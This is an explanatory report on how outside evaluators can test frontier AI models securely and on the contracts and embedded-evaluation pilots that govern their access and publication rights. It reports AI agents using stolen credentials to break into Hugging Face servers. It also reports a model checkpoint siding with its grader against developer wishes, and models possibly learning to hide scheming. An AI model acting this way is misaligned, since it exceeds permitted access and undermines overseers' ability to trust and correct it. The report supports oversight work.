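Secure access has to hide the developer's model from the evaluator and the evaluator's test questions from the developer. A developer that sees the questions may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model will then score better than it should. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a worse possibility, in which the developer trains the model to behave safely only on the tasks in the test.

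Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* why ordinary testing arrangements protect only one side's secrets. An evaluator who tests through the developer's API has to send the questions in readable form. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't easily verify that. By their reading of an earlier study, about half of 31 models showed strong signs of having been trained on benchmark questions. The developer could hand over the model's weights instead, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an outsider a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

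### Three levels of access

The amount of information that needs protecting depends on what the evaluator needs to see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the tester gets | What it can establish | What it could leak |
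|---|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | The model's answers and written reasoning, earlier checkpoints, and versions without safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Harmful answers and ways around the safeguards |
| 2: grey-box | The probabilities behind each word, and the option to train the model further on the tester's own data | More precise scores, and a better estimate of the most the model can do | Clues to the model's size and design |
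| 3: white-box | The model's full internal activity, and the option to alter it | Hidden abilities, and signs that a model is underperforming on purpose | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights |

The tester also gets more documents at each level, from a list of topics in the training data at level 1 to full internal test reports at level 3. Charnock and colleagues think level 1 suits minor updates and level 3 suits large jumps in ability. They consider level 2 clearly feasible for developers, because they think that it is unlikely to create serious security risks and that existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

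Probability scores can both help a tester and expose a developer. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then picks one. Suppose a model chooses the right letter on a multiple-choice question about viruses 30 percent of the time. If a black-box tester asks 100 times, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be 25 or 35 percent. A tester who can see the probabilities gets the exact figure by asking once.

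But the scores can also reveal the model's size. The model calculates them from a list of internal numbers, whose length is called the model's width, and larger models are usually wider. A model with a width of 8,000 might produce 100,000 scores at a time, one for each word in its vocabulary, but they all depend on those 8,000 numbers. If a tester collects a set of scores from each of many more than 8,000 prompts, only about 8,000 sets will be mathematically independent, and the rest can be calculated from them. The tester can therefore estimate the width by counting the independent sets. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others that inferred models' internal details from such scores.

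The developer can prevent this and keep most of the benefit by returning only the scores for the letters A to D. Each set then has four numbers, so at most four sets can be independent, however many questions the tester asks.

### A restricted interface

A developer can enforce such limits with a restricted API, which returns only what the evaluator's account allows. The developer can also limit the number of questions, record them and close the account when the test ends.

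This is already the usual method, and it works for models of any size because the model stays with the developer. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 this way. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes more access, including several versions of their safety filters and, in some cases, the filters' internal scores. The main drawback is that the developer's staff must spend time setting up and supervising the access.

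In principle, an API could also offer white-box access. The evaluator would ask for a measurement of the model's internal activity, and the developer's computers would send back the result without revealing the weights. But the developer could still read the test questions, and the evaluator would have to trust that the answers came from the right model.

### A room on the developer's premises

Some material is too sensitive to send to evaluators, so they have to examine it on site. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use, such as background checks, escorts, supervised reading rooms and a ban on connecting visitors' devices to the wireless network. An evaluator might work on one of the company's computers, with an account that shows only the necessary files and expires automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only part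 of the audit team.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI after the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They drew on about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the AI agents had used, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators were examining records after an incident, so their work doesn't show how well a full safety test would work under the same conditions.

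On-site testing is possible with the largest models but hard to expand, because each visitor needs a desk, a supervisor and time from the company's engineers. Visitors may also remember what they saw, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could pass on know-how without meaning to. If the evaluation runs on the developer's computer, the developer may be able to read the test questions.

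### A secure enclave

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read, can hide both the model and the questions. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. According to Anthropic, the operating system can't read this memory, and the debugging tools engineers normally use to watch a program don't work inside the enclave.

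The chip also calculates a fingerprint of the enclave's software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint with a key derived from its built-in secret, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. This signed fingerprint, called an attestation, lets both parties confirm which software will handle their data before they send any.

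Suppose an evaluator has 500 secret questions about chemical weapons, each with a definite answer, and a developer has an unreleased model. Under the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the test could go as follows:

1. The two parties agree that the only result will be the number of correct answers.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but can't look inside.
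3. The developer provides a dummy model that accepts the same kind of input as the real one, and the evaluator uses it to write and debug the test code.
4. Both parties request the attestation and compare the fingerprint with the one they expect.
5. They upload the model, the questions and their code. Either party can black out secret lines of code, but a program checks that these lines use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
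6. Both parties review the visible code. The enclave runs nothing until both approve.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the score to whoever the parties agreed should get it, and shuts down. The chip then destroys the temporary key.

Even an evaluator who hid code to leak the model's weights through the score could steal almost nothing in one run. A score from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, or about 9 bits of information. A model with 744 billion parameters (individual weights) contains about 6 trillion bits at 8 bits per parameter.

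In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests of a company's proprietary model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, an AI-auditing non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

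AVERI took out the model's answers, not only a score. It decrypted and graded them, then gave Google a confidential report. MINT Research notes that nobody published a safety score for the model, so the public learned that the method worked but not how well the model performed.

The protection was also weaker than in the ideal procedure. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the team found too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. Outsiders couldn't exactly rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement.

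An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it. In this pilot, Google owned both the cloud and the model being tested, so AVERI had to trust the company it wanted to hide its questions from. Using another company's cloud would reduce this problem, but Google would then have to send its model to a competitor's data centre.

### What an enclave costs

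Enclaves have handled increasingly large models. In 2024, Anthropic and the British institute tried one with GPT-2, a 2019 model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and five questions from a public biology collection. Neither the model nor the questions were secret, and Anthropic could see the evaluation code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and questions were in place. MINT Research reports that the secure computation itself took just over a minute.

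Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so it probably has well under 100 billion parameters. Publishing the hardware thus revealed a little about the model's size. The largest reported run used GLM-5.1, an openly available model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the enclave made that model 6.7 percent slower in ordinary use and 33.4 percent slower with a tool that reads the model's internal activity. A test that normally takes 30 hours would take about two hours longer in ordinary use and ten hours longer with the tool.

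Most of the larger delay comes from communication between the main processor and the AI chip, which the enclave has to encrypt. Normally, the processor records a long sequence of instructions and replays it with a single command. The tool for reading internal activity doesn't work with these recordings, so the processor has to send each instruction separately.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the same effect on newer chips. They simulated one step of a language model's work, with about 181 instructions. The enclave made the step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one at a time, but only 4 percent longer when it used a recording. Real models ran about 1 to 3 percent slower with good settings and 30 to 40 percent slower with standard ones. The Brussels think tank Pour Demain measured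 the slowdown of GLM-5.1 on a platform from Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's enclave company. Asad and Grunseid also work for an enclave company, and they did not check whether the enclave was secure.

So computing time is no longer a good reason to refuse an enclave test of a model that fits on one machine. Trask and colleagues say the main bottleneck is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. The largest models also can't be tested this way yet. They need many machines working together, and the Gemini pilot and these speed tests each used only one. OpenMined and Pour Demain scheduled a presentation for November 2026 on a proposed European pilot (OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2026)).

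### A zero-knowledge proof

An enclave's users have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead, and lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, without saying which is red. Your friend holds the balls behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were really the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

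For an AI model, the developer would first publish a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, which hides them but prevents the developer from switching to different weights later. The developer would then run the test and publish the score with a proof that the committed model produced the answers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the model.

The difficulty is that these proofs take a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, could prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 questions with one-word answers could take about five days. Longer answers would take more time, because the model needs a new run for every word. Later systems may be faster, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues thought such tools probably had to become more efficient before developers could rely on them for large computations.

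These proofs also protect only the developer, at least in the auditing schemes that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne examined in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). The developer runs the computation and can see the whole audit, including the questions. A zero-knowledge proof is therefore much less useful for a secret test than for a public one, where the developer already knows the questions and outsiders only want to know whether it reported the score honestly.

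### Government testers

Governments can have people with security clearances do the testing. These testers have passed background checks and, like the FDA's staff, risk prison if they leak a secret. They can also base their questions on classified knowledge.

Government testers have already worked with some of the most capable models. Hurel and colleagues report that the British institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that when Anthropic decided its first Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release, the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. Within a week, the institute published a warning that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

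A clearance makes a person more trustworthy but doesn't secure the computers. In the British institute's hacking exercise in July 2026, AI agents acted against outsiders without anyone leaking a secret. Clearances also don't keep test questions hidden, because a classified question sent through an ordinary API still reaches the company's computers. Government testers may therefore need enclaves as much as private testers do. NIST, the American agency that includes CAISI, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluation methods.

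This approach is also hard to expand. Few people have both a security clearance and the necessary AI skills, and governments don't always trust each other's testers, as the White House's request to delay British tests showed. CEPA adds that other governments don't want to depend on classified American assessments. If the results are secret too, outsiders have to trust the government instead of the developer.

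### What these methods can't settle

An attestation can prove which model was in the enclave during a test, but not that customers will get the same one. A developer could help by also serving its customers from enclaves and publishing the fingerprints. A Microsoft service already lets customers verify the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

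A model's fingerprint changes completely if the developer alters a single number in the model, so it can show that two versions differ but not whether the difference matters. Developers often update their models and filters, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that the conclusion expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

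Earlier versions of a model may also be worth testing. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that a model may begin to scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before release. In one scenario, Apollo found that a late checkpoint of an OpenAI model sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier checkpoint. An enclave can keep such checkpoints confidential, but the developer still has to save them and agree to supply them.

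Secure access also can't make up for a badly chosen test. If outsiders had run OpenAI's standard tests on the sycophantic GPT-4o update in an enclave, the results would have been authentic and just as reassuring, because none of the tests measured sycophancy. Enclaves may make it harder to follow up on a surprising result. Red-teamers often change their approach after reading an answer, but in the procedure above any change to the code needs another round of approval. That procedure works better for a fixed list of questions than for open-ended exploration.

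Realistic use is the hardest thing to reproduce in an enclave. Outgoing traffic could carry secrets, so the enclave has to restrict it, and testing an AI agent there has the same drawbacks as any other test without internet access.

Enclaves could make one kind of realistic test easier for outsiders to run. OpenAI predicts a new model's behaviour by replaying real conversations, but these are private, so it can't simply hand them to an evaluator. With an enclave, an evaluator could replay them through an unreleased model and see only the rates of misbehaviour, not the conversations or the model. Users would still have to accept this use of their conversations. And because replay stops after one reply, it couldn't show how people's behaviour changes over months of using the model.

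## Who decides what outside testers see and publish?

An enclave or a supervised reading room can protect a developer's secrets during a test, but someone still has to decide which models the evaluators examine and what they may tell the public afterwards. For frontier AI, the developer makes most of these decisions, usually in a contract that the evaluators sign before they start.

### What the contracts allow

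The best public evidence about these contracts is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), a blog post that ends with excerpts from the company's agreements with outside evaluators.

The excerpts define confidential information to include almost anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, technology or research during the work, as well as the terms of the agreement. The definition also covers whatever an unreleased model writes and whatever the evaluator discovers by using it. If an evaluator writes 500 questions, puts them to an unreleased model and counts the dangerous answers, that count is OpenAI's confidential information.

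An evaluator who wants to publish has to submit the text and wait for OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidential material and factual errors, but the excerpts don't set a deadline for its answer or limit its reasons for refusing.

The rules loosen once a model is public. One excerpt defines a "non-public model" by its status on the day the evaluator proposes to publish, so results obtained before release can stop being confidential once OpenAI releases the model. Another lets researchers publish results from a generally available version without approval. The two excerpts are not quite consistent, because the first still requires approval for every publication. They may come from different agreements.

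The definition of a non-public model also covers "versions and snapshots", and outsiders often test a checkpoint that customers never get. METR, for example, tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. Under these terms, METR would have needed OpenAI's permission to publish the results even after anyone could use GPT-4.5. An evaluator can repeat the test on the public version only if the test didn't depend on access that ordinary customers lack. OpenAI has given some evaluators models with fewer safeguards and let some read a model's unedited reasoning.

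Confidentiality for other information ends after two years, unless it is a trade secret. Two years is a long time in AI. METR first got access to o1-preview on 3 September 2024. If this term applied to METR, it would have had to wait until 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, to publish what OpenAI told it about o1-preview on that first day.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to review drafts, since an evaluator can reveal dangerous or valuable information without realizing it. It has also approved several detailed reports, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. When outsiders reviewed its safety tests of gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

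But approved reports can't show how often a developer refuses. Suppose evaluators write ten reports, four of them critical, and the developer blocks two of the critical ones. Readers see eight reports, 25 percent of them critical, when the true share is 40 percent. If the evaluators could at least announce that two reports were missing, readers would know the true share was between 20 and 40 percent.

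METR used a somewhat different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. Four developers gave it access and approved which non-public facts appeared in the report. Approving facts gives a developer less control than approving the whole text, because the evaluator can draw its own conclusions from the facts that remain. But the developer still has a lot of control, since it can change those conclusions by withholding a worrying fact.

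Payment may also give a developer influence over evaluators. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, though some decline, and payment never depends on a particular result. METR is among those that take no money for risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does accept free access to the models. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore depends on the developer's willingness to work with it again for its next assessment.

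### When the final version is too late

Most of these contracts were written for tests run shortly before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, for three reasons. First, a developer's staff may use a model long before customers do, and a misaligned model could do serious damage in that period, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Second, many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can learn about those by questioning the model. Third, evaluation awareness makes a finished model's good behaviour hard to interpret.

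Apollo's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to enter the site's servers and obtain information for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

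That is clearly right, but an embedded evaluator, working inside the company for weeks or months, might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's employees had employee-level access and didn't prevent it. Apollo also has an interest in the argument, because it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

A three-week exercise, whose results METR published in October 2026, offers better evidence for Apollo's point about procedures. A METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents. They found that when the exercise began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). An outsider could have questioned a finished model for months without discovering this. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable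 models.

The same episode also suggests that OpenAI will let outsiders publish embarrassing findings, at least sometimes. It had been less open about the Hugging Face incident itself, since the agreed scope of METR's investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

### Two pledges

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. According to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026), Altman said the evaluators would get desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish what they found.

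OpenAI's next announcement, on 22 September, was vaguer. The company said outside groups would assess models during training, and that it might bring the groups into its offices for the most sensitive work. It was talking to METR and Redwood Research but named no partner and set no terms of access.

OpenAI also published a list of principles for assessors. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle is that the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor makes it public. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time. The delay is sensible when a finding would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a company doesn't monitor something it should, because customers and regulators may want to know before the company fixes it.

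### Three dismissals

On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). After the three published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI added that its decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out".

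The three researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied giving *The Information* the concerns about monitoring Astra that it published on 1 September.

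The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have withheld the details to protect the former employees' privacy, or to avoid looking bad. Korbak may have told METR more than the rules allowed, or the rules may have been unclear. An employee who answers an investigator's questions all day must repeatedly decide what is necessary to share, and a cautious company will want less shared than a thorough investigator will.

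The dismissals could limit what evaluators learn, whatever the true reason for them. Other employees know that a colleague who dealt with METR lost his job and says it was because of those dealings, so the safest course for them is to tell outsiders as little as possible. The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end that work, and six weeks later it signed a new agreement with METR.

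### The November agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
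| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

These evaluators can see much more than METR or Apollo usually could before a release, and they have weeks or months instead of days. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers them checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring records and conversations with its researchers, according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

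Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce controls what its report argues, although OpenAI reads the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

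Transluce will also examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, the kind Apollo's argument is mainly about, but it is not allowed to publish any results about that model. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Someone with influence over OpenAI will therefore read the findings, but only inside the organisation. The Pentagon's test office similarly reports on weapons to the department that buys them.

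Apollo's terms improve on those in the 2025 excerpts in an important way, since OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding simply for being unfavourable. OpenAI may still ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. This limit may be hard to enforce, because the evidence for an unfavourable finding will often be confidential too.

Apollo and Transluce can both describe the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. A developer gives up very little by allowing this, since "we asked for the training data and did not get it" reveals no trade secret. It also lets readers see whether evaluators who reported no problems had a real chance of finding any.

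### Talking to employees

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to a company's staff. Theranos's staff knew that its blood-testing machine was failing long before investors or patients did. OpenAI lets Apollo talk to some of its researchers, but controls which ones Apollo talks to and what Apollo can report.

If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently.

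Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can look for the gap in the records and report it if it finds one. If the records are out of scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions, but it can't repeat what the engineer said.

There is a reasonable case for this rule, since engineers can be mistaken about systems they don't run, and a public report shouldn't rest on a casual remark. The approved list is harder to defend because an employee with a concern has to accept that the company will know about the conversation beforehand. After the dismissals in October, few will want to do that.

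Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

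OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also said it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Still, Altman promised employee-like access in September, and OpenAI had not delivered it by December.

Secrecy is at most part of the explanation. It would explain the redactions and keeping evaluators off Slack, where staff may discuss unreleased products, customers and each other. It is a weaker explanation for limiting METR's first assessment to one training run, since people cleared to read the records of the largest run could probably be trusted with those of a smaller one. Staff time is a more likely reason for that limit, because every assessment needs engineers to prepare data and answer questions.

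Mowshowitz thinks the four evaluators are good choices and that people should be glad of the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them. But he thinks the pilots fall well short of the pledge, and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like ordinary contract work. He cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

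### One part of one model

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo complained publicly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI understood the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

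OpenAI's announcement seems to support Apollo. It listed four claims for Apollo to check: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't bring out such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", which is much more than one part of one model's training. The two sides may be talking about different stages of the pilot, but Meinke's complaint was about the full scope.

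With such a narrow scope, Apollo could disprove the first claim but hardly confirm it. If training has ten parts and a bad incentive is equally likely to be in any of them, an evaluator who examines one part has at most a 10 percent chance of finding it. The evaluator might also miss gradual changes, such as the growing tendency to side with the grader that Apollo had found by comparing checkpoints of an OpenAI model. Training records contain no evidence about the third claim, which concerns how employees later used the models.

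Nightingale's researchers likewise warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo had said before the work began that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it went ahead anyway. That was risky but probably reasonable, because the right to describe the work's limits allowed Meinke to complain. Under the terms in the 2025 contract excerpts, the scope of the work would have been confidential.

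### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named its partner first, announcing on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture bought in January, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

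On paper, Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators is closer to the September pledges than OpenAI's pilots are. Anthropic wrote that the evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, could observe models during training and could speak directly to staff. It also wanted them to report incidents and tell the public about risks. But it acknowledged that many details were unsettled, including what evaluators should see and how they should report it. OpenAI's terms look worse partly because Transluce and Apollo have published them.

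Accenture's independence is doubtful. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations. Constantin described this as Anthropic paying its own evaluator, which goes somewhat beyond Anthropic's wording. She also noted that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet. Accenture could lose a great deal of business if its relationship with Anthropic deteriorated, whereas METR would lose only its access.

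Anthropic has also worked with METR, whose November report described how much the company was using AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report alarmed some people in the field and prompted calls for regulation. A developer that wanted only flattering publicity would not have cooperated with the assessment, although investors also like to hear about fast progress.

### Taking the decision away from the developer

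All these arrangements depend on the developer's consent, and a developer that dislikes the results can offer less next time. There are three main proposals for changing this.

On 29 September 2026, six developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and under it the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. So the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards that the auditors might check.

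The Accord could still help, because it commits companies that have shown less interest in embedded evaluators than OpenAI and Anthropic have. But a company that hires its own auditor can define the task narrowly. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four November agreements as fulfilling its Accord commitments. Apollo was complaining about one of those agreements within weeks.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, which outlined a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The shorter wait, 60 days, includes about 43 weekdays, four times as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic has since adopted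 a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model.

This would change the balance more than the Accord does. A drug company shows the FDA its confidential data because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and a developer that needed permission to train would be in a similar position. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to keep out competitors. The worry is fair because the proposal comes from the head of Anthropic, which can bear a fixed compliance cost more easily than a small rival can. A law could reduce the problem by covering only the most capable models.

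A law would also have to settle who may publish the findings. Otherwise the government could see all of them while almost none reached the public, as happened for decades with drug trials.

The third proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommends that independent auditors verify specific safety and security claims, using deep but secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly has evaluators try to confirm or refute a developer's claims and report the outcome publicly. Neither proposal can compel a company to cooperate, but a law or the Accord could require the specific practices that either one describes.

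Checking claims also guards against mistaking access for evidence. A company can truthfully announce that six experts spent four months in its offices, but the public can't learn from this what the experts were able to rule out. Suppose the company claims that its models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempt, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the rate of attempts at 1 in 1,000. A million transcripts could still contain about 1,000 attempts, and more if the evaluators sometimes fail to recognise one. Readers can do this calculation themselves if the report gives the number of transcripts, how the evaluators chose them and how well they recognise planted examples. None of those details would help a competitor copy the model.
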